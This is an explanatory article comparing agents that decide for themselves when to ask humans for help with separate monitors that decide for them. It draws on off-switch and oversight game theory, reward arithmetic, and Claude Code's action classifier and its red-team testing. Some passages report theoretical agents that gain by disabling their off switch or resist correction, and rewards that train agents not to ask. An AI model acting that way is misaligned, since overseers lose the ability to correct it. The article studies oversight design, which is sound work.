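# Who decides when an AI agent asks for help: the agent's own trained policy or a separate monitor

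## What it means for an agent to ask for help, and who can decide that it should

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files or web pages, runs commands, and uses the results to decide what to do next. A language model usually makes these decisions. Most agents eventually reach a step where a person could help, because the instructions leave something out or because a mistake would be serious. Builders can make asking for help one of the actions the agent learns to choose, or they can have a separate component watch the agent and stop it when a person is needed.

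The question now comes up routinely for people who run several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for the same person. The first has to total each day's sales and needs to know which time zone to use for the start and end of the day. The second is writing a shop's checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused until that person can look at their questions.

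### A coding agent and two date formats

The running example is similar to the time-zone question but simpler. A customer asks a coding agent to add a date column to a sales export but doesn't specify a format. A reader in London would read 03/04/2026 as the third of April, while a reader in Chicago would read it as the fourth of March. The agent can look for a clue in the existing code, guess, or ask.

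In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy is the trained rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has observed, such as the request and the files read so far. The action space is the set of possible actions, such as opening a file, editing one, running the tests or finishing. A reward is a number that scores an attempt. During training, the agent makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from low-scoring attempts less likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right, so the agent gets the same reward for guessing the correct date format as for asking about the format and getting it right.

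Builders let an agent ask for help by enlarging its action space. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) adds every question that natural language can express, and adds every possible answer to what the agent can observe. *Just Ask* (2019), a study of agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building, adds a single action, a fixed question about what to do next. An agent that takes it stays where it is, and a program with access to the route returns the next move on the shortest path. *Learning to Trust* (2025) includes a pursuit game in which the target keeps moving while the agent stands still to ask, so asking sets the agent back even without an explicit penalty.

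### Clarification, approval, handover, abstention

A help request is any move by which an agent seeks information, permission or a takeover. In a clarification, the agent requests missing information about the task, such as "Day first or month first?" In an approval request, the agent has already chosen an action and wants permission to take it, as in "May I overwrite last year's exports?" In a handover, the agent passes control to someone else for one or more steps. Abstention differs from all three because the agent declines, receives no help and takes no further steps. Much of the mathematics in this area deals with abstention and only partly applies to questions.

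One airline task in Wu, Huang and colleagues' *HAS-Bench* (2026) shows how clarification differs from approval. The customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. With no human involved, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When the agent could interact with a human, a question settled which cabin to book, and the agent received separate authorisation before making the change. Wu and colleagues sort human input by what it acts on. Clarification acts on the input, feedback on the output, and control, which covers approvals and takeovers, on the action.

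The conditions that should trigger each request differ too. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) write these conditions as a program for an enterprise assistant with seven possible actions. The assistant should escalate if only an authorised human could permit the request or if the policy requires human review. It should ask for clarification if it lacks a required fact that only the customer can supply, and for confirmation if an action has a side effect the customer has not yet consented to.

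These conditions suggest that the two designs may suit different requests. The agent doing the work is in the best position to notice that two date formats fit a request equally well, and so to ask which one is wanted. A separate monitor can often recognize a dangerous command, such as one that deletes a production database, without knowing what the agent intended. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on vague instructions for running servers, and its results are consistent with this. When an instruction left out which machine or branch to act on, agents had a specific question to ask, and they asked more often the less the instruction specified. Raising the potential damage gave them no missing fact to ask about, and so prompted no question. An agent that asks good clarifying questions may therefore still fail to seek approval where it should.

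Papers define the terms differently, which makes results hard to compare. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both clarifying questions and outright refusals as abstentions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats abstention as a pause, after which the agent asks for the missing input, makes one limited check or hands over to a human operator with the full context. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has separate calls for abstaining and asking. An agent can declare an abstention and give its reason, or it can ask a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. Such a default would be a sensible compromise in the date column example, but it would defeat the purpose of asking in the deleted database example.

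### Two designs and the range between them

In the first design, asking for help is one of the policy's outputs, shaped by the same training as the others. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent an ask_human() tool alongside its ordinary tools, and the agent decides whether to call it. Han and colleagues' assistant also has this design, since one model chooses among answering, asking, calling a tool and refusing. A policy can also learn to ask by imitating examples instead of through reinforcement learning, and it still decides for itself.

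In the second design, a monitor outside the policy decides, using its own inputs and either its own training or a fixed rule. Some monitors are very simple. The one in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) counts a sub-task as failed when it runs past a step limit, and calls a human after more than three failures in a row. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a similar rule as a baseline, raising an alert when a robot moves less than four centimetres in twelve seconds or explores no new ground in ten seconds. Rules like these catch an agent that is stuck, but they would miss a wrong guess about the date format, because the agent would finish promptly and without an error.

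Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains both designs. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent has a tool, AskUserQuestion, for asking the user questions. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. It never receives the results of those calls, so hostile text in a file cannot manipulate it directly. The classifier doesn't review ordinary file edits inside the working directory, so an edit that puts the month first in a date would be caught only if the agent asked about it. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions.

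Statisticians studied the same design choice in classifiers that may decline to answer, long before language-model agents existed. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls the part that answers the "predictor" and the part that declines the "rejector", and distinguishes three architectures by what passes between the two.

- A separated rejector sees only the input. It filters cases before the predictor touches them, so builders can attach it to any predictor and can see why a case went no further. It cannot learn much from the predictor's mistakes, and in practice it mostly serves to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data.
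- A dependent rejector also sees the predictor's output or confidence, and usually declines when the confidence falls below a threshold. Builders can add it to an existing model. It is only as good as the confidence score it reads.
- An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, with "decline" as one more possible output. Training fits both jobs to the task together, which can improve both, but the builder may need a new learning algorithm, and nobody can separate the two components' effects afterwards.

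The three types of rejector handle the date column request differently. A separated rejector lets it pass because requests for date columns are common. A dependent rejector stops it because it has access to the policy's probabilities, which are nearly equal for the two formats. An integrated rejector is a policy that outputs the question itself. Claude Code's classifier is closest to the dependent type because it reads the agent's proposed action, but it judges risk from that action and does not read the agent's confidence.

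The component that decides when to ask can be separate from the main policy and still be trained like a policy. In *Ask-AC* (2022), a small binary model chooses between "ask" and "execute" before the main policy acts, and this model can be trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (2016) also uses a separate binary policy, which is penalised for each question and learns to maximise total reward. Both components resemble monitors in structure but have the incentives of a policy, and those incentives matter more than structure to the disagreement between policy and monitor designs.

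The comparison with classifiers is limited because an agent decides whether to ask at every step, while a classifier decides only once per case. A case the classifier rejects leaves the system, but an agent that asks receives an answer, which may be good, bad or late. A rule for when to ask therefore has to include an estimate of how much that answer is worth.

### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose a right result pays 1 and a wrong one costs λ. Asking costs c, in the same units. Working alone, the agent gets the right result with probability p; with help it does so with probability q. The expected payoffs are:

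- acting alone: p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ
- asking first: q − λ(1 − q) − c = q(1 + λ) − λ − c

Asking is better when the second line is larger. The λ at the end of each line cancels, and dividing by (1 + λ) gives the rule that the agent should ask when p is below q − c/(1 + λ).

For example, suppose help is right 95% of the time (q = 0.95) and asking a question takes away a fifth of the value of a success (c = 0.2). If a wrong format gains nothing but does no harm, λ is 0 and the threshold is 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. If a wrong format corrupts a customer's accounts and does three times as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 3 and the threshold rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

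| | λ = 0 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when p is below | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Payoff from asking | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Payoff from a coin flip (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Payoff alone after finding a clue (p = 0.85) | 0.85 | 0.40 |

If there is no clue, the agent should ask in both cases. If the existing code contains a few day-first dates and p rises to 0.85, the agent should go ahead when errors would do little harm and ask when they would do a lot. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so no fixed confidence threshold can be right for every task. Under-asking means failing to ask when the benefit of help outweighs the burden of asking, and over-asking means asking when it doesn't.

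*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the rule that covers many possible intentions and questions. A question's value is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question's value exceeds its cost, the agent acts. For the date column, that value is (q − p)(1 + λ), which gives the same threshold as above. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds an assistant on the same comparison.

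The decision to ask for help should depend on the gap between p, the agent's chance of success alone, and q, its chance with help. Rules that set a separate threshold for each number can go wrong. One baseline in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* requests assistance when the robot's predicted progress alone is below 0.2 and the predicted outcome with help is above 0.2. Read as probabilities, these thresholds would make a robot ask when p is 0.19 and q is 0.21, where help adds only 0.02, but not when p is 0.25 and q is 0.95, where help adds 0.70.

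The rule stops depending on p at two extremes. One is when nobody answers. Help then changes nothing and q equals p, so the condition becomes p < p − c/(1 + λ), which no p satisfies if c is above zero. Suppose the policy starts by asking in 10 of every 100 attempts at the date column, with λ = 0 and no clue in the code. When a person answers, the ten attempts with a question earn an average reward of 0.75 and the other ninety average 0.5, so training makes asking more common. When nobody answers, the ten average only 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Asking then earns less than guessing, so training drives it towards zero however uncertain the agent is.

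At the other extreme, asking has no cost and always helps (c = 0 and q above p), so the agent should always ask. Even when asking has a cost, always asking can be better than never asking if unaided guesses are poor. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, considers the case where each error costs 1 and answers are sometimes wrong. An agent that always asks loses, on average, the cost of the question plus the answer's error rate. If that sum is smaller than the average error of the best unaided guess, always asking beats every rule that never asks. A rule that asks selectively could do better still.

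Even when someone is available to answer, q can fall towards p. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, a language model plays the human (a simulated user) and gives the missing detail only if the question targets a specific gap. It answers anything vaguer with "irrelevant question", and the agent learns nothing from asking. Asking a person who has stopped reading the requests has much the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent puts to them. Most of the permission prompts probably concern harmless commands, but where people approve by reflex, the request adds delay and very little protection.

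Like q, the cost c is not simply given. Wang and colleagues split it into the interruption when a question arrives, the time taken to answer it and the delay to the task. They also let the agent search for the answer, which the simple rule leaves out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the code reveals the customer's format, and that one search finds it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search then has a 0.48 chance of success, but if it fails, the chance for the next falls to about 0.18, and asking looks better. They also show that an agent with other work to do can gain by asking earlier, since the person can answer in the meantime. When several agents share one person, no ranking of questions that scores each agent separately is optimal. The threshold is therefore exact for one agent making one decision, but only a first approximation for anything larger.

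### Where the two designs part

A policy and a monitor that apply this rule with the same p, q, c and λ should ask for help at the same moments. The two designs differ in where those numbers come from, and p is the hardest to get.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe the classical version of the threshold, Chow's rule from 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a right answer carries none, a classifier should decline when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the penalty for declining. This is the asking threshold with q = 1 and λ = 0. The rule assumes that the confidence scores are the true probabilities. When a model has estimated them from data, Hendrickx and colleagues advise setting the threshold from the classifier's measured rates of true and false positives instead. Inaccurate estimates can substantially lower an agent's score. At λ = 3, an agent that is right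 70% of the time but estimates its chances at 92% will act without asking and score −0.2 on average, when asking would have scored 0.6.

When the agent's own policy decides whether to ask, the estimate of p is usually implicit in the same parameters that generate the code. Training only has to make the resulting choices score well, so the estimate need not be accurate. A monitor can learn an explicit estimate from records of when the agent was right, or it can count failures without estimating p.

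Whoever writes the reward sets c for a policy, and small choices in the reward can have large effects. *PACT* (2026), a system for household-style robot assistance, gives a reward of 1 for correctly not asking, −1 for wrongly not asking, 1 − c for a needed question and −c for an unneeded one. Under the rule above with λ = 1 and q = 1, the threshold at c = 0.2 is 0.90. *PACT*'s threshold is lower because an unneeded question also forfeits the 1 that the robot would have earned by acting correctly. For a single decision, asking has the higher expected reward only when p is below (2 − c)/3, or 0.60. When p is between 0.60 and 0.90, this reward trains the robot not to ask, even though it should under the ideal rule.

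If a monitor uses a threshold, c can still be adjusted after training. Wang and colleagues mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents escalate according to thresholds that staff can change when few people are on duty. A policy trained with one value of c may need retraining to use another. Hendrickx and colleagues note the same difficulty for rejectors trained jointly with their predictors.

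Training also affects the estimate itself. Every reward that teaches a policy to finish tasks also changes how often it asks for help, intentionally or not. Even a ternary reward, which scores right answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately, can lead a model to always abstain or never abstain. A monitor trained only to predict the agent's errors isn't rewarded for finishing tasks, so it gains nothing from a confident guess. If its builders instead reward it for completed tasks and few interruptions, it has the same incentives as the policy.

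## The case for making the request one of the agent's own actions

The case for letting the policy decide when to ask for help rests on four claims: the agent has information about its own uncertainty that nobody else has, the need for help often appears partway through a task, only the agent can phrase a useful question, and training can credit a question for consequences many steps later. If all four hold, a monitor has to infer from outside the information that the agent already has.

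### Whether the agent knows more about its own uncertainty

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an early test of this claim. In one set-up, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was correct, which it did encouragingly well on many kinds of task. In another, researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. That ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predicted probabilities matched the real success rates poorly.

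Even if an agent can estimate well whether it will succeed, that is a reason to let it decide when to ask for help only if an outside model can't make the estimate equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict, from a question alone, whether each of them would answer it correctly. The two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, and the same was true for Llama's.

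*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found a small exception. The study trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activations or another model's. Across full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so one model's activations can also predict another's errors. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The advantage seems to come from information about which facts the model has memorised, which is little help when an agent needs to know a customer's preferred date format.

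The claim is stronger when it concerns what the agent has seen. A coding agent that has read forty files has evidence about the date format that a monitor lacks if it sees only the agent's commands. Builders can provide much of that evidence by giving the monitor the same files, but this makes the monitor cost more to run and exposes it to hostile text in those files.

### Timing, wording and delayed credit

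*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a task in which the need for help appears late. A user hosting a party that starts at 8 PM wants an agent to give smart-lock access to everyone invited by e-mail. The agent can easily connect to the lock and search the e-mail. Then it has to decide which messages count as invitations and, later, when the guests' access should end.

In *Just Ask*, a navigation agent's success rate rose by at least 15% when it asked questions along the way, with an average of one per route. But a separate monitor can also check the agent at every step, and it can learn when to ask without any change to the policy that does the task. *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) froze a trained navigation policy and trained a second policy to decide when to call a human operator. The second policy took as input the goal and the first policy's internal encoding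 of the camera image. Its reward combined success and progress with a penalty for calling the operator.

The wording of a request affects how much work it creates for the person who answers. *Asking Before Acting* points out that most earlier systems of this kind asked a human for the correct next action, so the human had to work out the task. A specific question such as "Day first or month first?" takes a second to answer. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, vague questions get no useful reply. A language model acting as the monitor could read the agent's history and write the question itself, but it would then be repeating much of the agent's work. Approval requests and handovers need less careful wording, so this argument mainly supports letting the agent ask its own clarifying questions.

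Reinforcement learning can also reward a question for a result that comes much later. It usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Suppose the coding agent asks about the date format twenty steps before it finishes. Asking lowers the reward by 0.2 immediately and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.95. At γ = 0.99, the improvement is worth 0.45 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.37, so training favours asking. At γ = 0.9, it is worth only about 0.05, so training favours guessing. The agent also learns only from consequences that affect its reward. If the customer discovers the wrong dates a month after delivery, the mistake has no effect on training. A separate asking policy can learn from delayed rewards just as well.

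### Early agents that learned to ask

An agent learning without a teacher can need a very long period of trial and error. To speed up learning, Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent an extra action, querying a teacher, which it could take in any state at a fixed cost. The agent estimated the value of information to choose between querying and acting in the environment. In a maze and in the Atari game Freeway, it earned more total reward with the teacher than with reinforcement learning alone.

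In *Learning When and What to Ask*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) let the agent choose what kind of information to request. According to *Asking for Knowledge* (2022), the options include information about the agent's current state, its goal and a possible subgoal. In simulated navigation, requests made up about a quarter of the agent's actions, and its success rate was up to seven times what it achieved alone. Here too, one policy handled requests and another handled navigation.

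In both systems, the agent could learn from experience when asking was worthwhile. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, wanted an agent to ask in situations where it had never received any feedback. Their agent looked at an image of a handwritten digit and chose one of eleven actions. Ten actions each named a digit, with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh asked for help and always gave a reward of 0.25. After training on digits alone, the agent saw pictures of clothing. No digit is correct for an ankle boot, and even on a digit a random guess would have an average reward of only 0.1, so asking for help is the sensible choice.

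An ordinary learner chose the help action for less than 2% of clothing images. Its single neural network extrapolated from digits to clothing and nearly always predicted a high reward for one of the ten digit actions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues instead trained many networks on the same data. The networks all predicted a reward of 0.25 for the help action, but their predictions for the other actions varied when the image was a boot. In the most cautious version, the algorithm repeatedly drew 20 networks and improved the policy against whichever gave it the lowest reward. When the policy had to handle only a single new image, it chose help for 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only about 2% of new digit images. Many of the letters it didn't ask about looked like digits, such as "o" and "s". When one policy had to handle all the clothing images together, it chose help for 29%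 of them.

The help action in this experiment is a form of abstention, because it gives the agent a small reward but no answer. The result still matters for requests, since the agent became cautious without any examples of when caution was right. It did so because the algorithm tracked what the training data did not settle. A monitor could use disagreement between networks in the same way, so the method doesn't depend on which of them decides when to ask.

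Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later studied whether an agent can learn safely by asking for help when some mistakes are irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they proved that in general an agent must either query a mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn without catastrophic risk, the rate of queries can fall towards zero while the agent's performance approaches the mentor's.

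*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward in an environment with infinitely many states. The agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met, so it needs a reliable measure of similarity. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. Over T steps, the bound on how far the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps give about 32,000 for n = 1 and about 534,000 for n = 10, and a coding agent's situation has far more than ten dimensions.

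### The off-switch game

These agents ask because asking earns reward or avoids a risk that the designers built into the problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general reason why an agent might let a person decide. A robot works for a human but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it continue or switches it off. The robot and the human both receive the action's value to her if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

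Suppose the robot is the coding agent, and it is about to overwrite last year's exports. There is a 60% chance that the customer wants this. Overwriting them is worth 10 to her if she does and −10 if she doesn't.

| Agent's choice | She wants it (60%) | She doesn't (40%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | +6 |

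Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the customer stops only the overwrites she doesn't want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The theorem shows that an agent that shares the human's goals, and knows it is unsure of them, would choose to wait without a monitor forcing it to. This doesn't yet favour the policy design over a monitor. Waiting is free in the game, so a monitor that stopped the agent before every action would also earn 6.

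The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If the customer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so waiting is better than acting only when e is below 0.4.

An overconfident agent tolerates far fewer of the customer's mistakes before it stops asking her. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that she wants the overwrite, when the true chance is 60%, and that she errs 10% of the time. By the agent's estimates, acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. At the true chance, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic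 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very unsure robot defers so often that it is of little use.

Uncertainty is also not enough if the agent is uncertain about the wrong things. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Carey's earlier result that an agent with mistaken assumptions about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

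### When the agent has private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an agent can do better by not asking, even when it shares the human's goals and she never makes a mistake.

In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

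| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the agent runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. Running the old code loses at most 1, and the human can now infer from a request that the code is new.

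This undermines the hope that shared goals would make agents defer, but it also supports letting the agent choose when to ask. A monitor that stopped every deletion would earn 1 on average, because the human learns nothing from a stop that happens every time. The best solution is for the agent to say which code it has, so that the human can approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal choice.

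Partial improvements in communication can instead make the agent wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the agent from always waiting to almost never waiting. In another version of the file example, telling the human her full version number instead of only its first digit makes the agent wait less often, while the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Their games assume that asking itself doesn't reduce the payoff, so they leave out the usual reason for not asking.

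### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati add costs and let the interaction continue over many steps. A fixed, pretrained policy proposes each action, and a second policy, which they call the agent, decides whether to ask about it. Like Ask-AC's binary model, this second policy is structurally separate but learns from reward. Each step works as follows:

1. The fixed policy proposes an action.
2. The agent chooses "play" or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses "trust" or "oversee".
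3. If the agent plays, the action goes ahead whatever the human chose. It also goes ahead if the agent asks and the human trusts.
4. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down.

The human therefore cannot override the agent when it plays. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out an override to study situations where forced intervention is impractical and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

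Their first theorem gives conditions under which the agent's preference for autonomy doesn't harm the human. It assumes that the interaction is a potential game, meaning that whenever one player changes behaviour, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared score. The human's payoff can also include a part that is outside the score and depends only on what the agent does. The "ask-burden" assumption is that this part doesn't shrink when the agent switches from asking to playing. This assumption would fail for a manager who enjoys the agent's questions or learns about the business from them.

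Under these assumptions, if switching from "ask" to "play" in some state leaves the agent no worse off, it leaves the human no worse off either. Any gain for the agent must come from the shared score, which is also part of the human's payoff, and the switch doesn't reduce the rest of the human's payoff.

The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiments. The theorem then becomes trivial, because any gain for the agent is by definition a gain for the human. The hard part is writing a reward that captures what the human cares about. Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, a switch that helps the agent can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40.

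### A lava grid and a smart lock

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 × 12 grid. The fixed policy had learned an efficient route to a goal before they placed lava across it in three places. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know where the goal was, so oversight replaced the proposed move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the players' rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%.

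A more realistic test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools to carry out vague instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small map of safe and risky states. Two separately fine-tuned versions of one 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3.

In the smart-lock scenario, acting without oversight has an 80% chance of letting in the wrong guests and a 75% chance of giving them access for too long. Each mistake subtracts 40 from the score, and completing the task adds 30. The expected score for an agent that never asks is therefore 30 − 62 = −32. Asking and overseeing at every step gives about −18. Overman and Bayati report about +21 for asking only at the two risky points, but this seems too high because it subtracts only 6 for interaction and leaves out the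 30% chance that oversight halts the task. Counting halts and both players' interaction penalties, as they do for constant asking, gives between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still clearly the best of the three.

Across ten training runs, the trained agent asked in an average of 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. Its average reward on 30 scenarios held back from training rose from about −20 to +8.4. The agent clearly learned to tell the two kinds of state apart, but the experiment made that fairly easy. When the agent had to set the guests' access, the description of the state mentioned that the user had given no end time, so the agent didn't have to notice the gap itself. Its instructions also told it to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky. It already asked in about 85% of risky states before training, so training mostly removed unnecessary questions. The algorithm also scored each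 decision only by the reward at that step, so the experiment doesn't test whether training can credit a question for consequences that come much later.

Shared rewards also don't guarantee that the players will learn to cooperate. Suppose that at the guest-list decision the agent always plays and the human always trusts, for an expected loss of 32. If only the agent changes, asking adds 3 to the loss and the human approves the action anyway. If only the human changes, overseeing adds 3 and she still can't stop the action. Neither gains by changing alone, although changing together would replace the expected loss of 32 with a loss of 6 from asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is one with the least possible oversight, but players learning independently could still settle on a worse one. The language models started far from this outcome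 because both already favoured caution in risky states. Real supervisors who approve requests by reflex might start much closer to it.

### When both sides have private information

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (July 2026), Tong shows that private information can produce a similar failure. Tong keeps the shared reward and the same four choices, but only the human knows what she values, and only the agent knows how good the proposed action is.

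In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes quickly grasping an item on a high shelf. The grasp is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if its bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors have found a damaged bracket. The operator can't see it and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would step in only if she thought the chance was above about 34%. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve the grasp. Asking would then reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

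The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the bracket is damaged, and she stops the grasp. The robot sees only a 50% chance that she minds such damage, but averaged over sound and damaged shelves, the arrangement is still worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. Unnecessary requests would make each request weaker evidence of damage. If the robot also asked before every safe grasp, a request would leave the operator's estimate at 30%, and she would go back to approving everything.

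Repeated experience can also correct the operator's belief. She can learn from damaging accidents, since 90% of hazardous grasps in the example end with a dropped item or a toppled stack. The robot can also ask when she will approve the current grasp anyway, which won't stop that grasp but will lead her to take the next request seriously. Tong shows that asking in this way is better than never asking if the robot thinks the operator is likely enough to mind the damage, but doesn't work out the best combination of the two.

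Tong's robot has fewer options than a real one would need. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it can't switch itself off, and its request contains no words. If the robot could report the damaged bracket and the operator believed the report, the robot would avoid the problem on the first grasp. A monitor without the sensor readings could stop the robot and call the operator, but she would still put the risk at 30% and approve the grasp.

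## The case for giving the decision to a separate monitor

There are good reasons to let a separate monitor decide when an agent asks for help, even though the monitor often has less information about the task than the agent does. Builders can keep the monitor separate from the rewards that shape the agent, add it to an existing agent, adjust it after deployment and test it on its own.

### Why keep the decision outside the policy

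Suppose again that a guess at the date format is right half the time. An outcome reward trains the agent to do whatever finishes the task most often. Past attempts can instead be used to train a monitor to predict whether the agent will be right, with a penalty equal to the square of the monitor's error. The average penalty is lowest when the monitor predicts the true chance. Here, a prediction of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25, while a prediction of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 when the agent is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, or 0.41 on average.

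Predicting failure can also be easier than avoiding it. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a neural network to steer a simulated car by imitating a rule-based driver. The network drove poorly alone. They trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict when the first would steer very differently from the rule-based driver, which would then take over. With this monitor, the same steering network drove the test tracks perfectly, and the rule-based driver was in control only 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. Zhang and Cho suggest that the safety policy had the simpler task, since it might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one.

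An operator can also change a monitor's threshold without retraining anything, as OpenTable's staff do. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the logic of Chow's rule to a language model that can pass its decision to a person. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $20, the model should pass the decision on when its chance of being right is below 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. If a review costs $4, the threshold falls to 0.8. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers content moderation, calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's hourly pay. It then chooses the threshold using cases held back from the monitor's training.

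A separate monitor is also easier to test, because it can judge a proposed command without anyone rerunning the agent that proposed it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89%. The testers rejected only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, they weren't working on their own code, and developers with something to lose may be more careful.

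Outsiders can test a monitor in the same way. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen its classifier. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Correcting a policy that asks too rarely is harder, because retraining may also change how the agent does the task.

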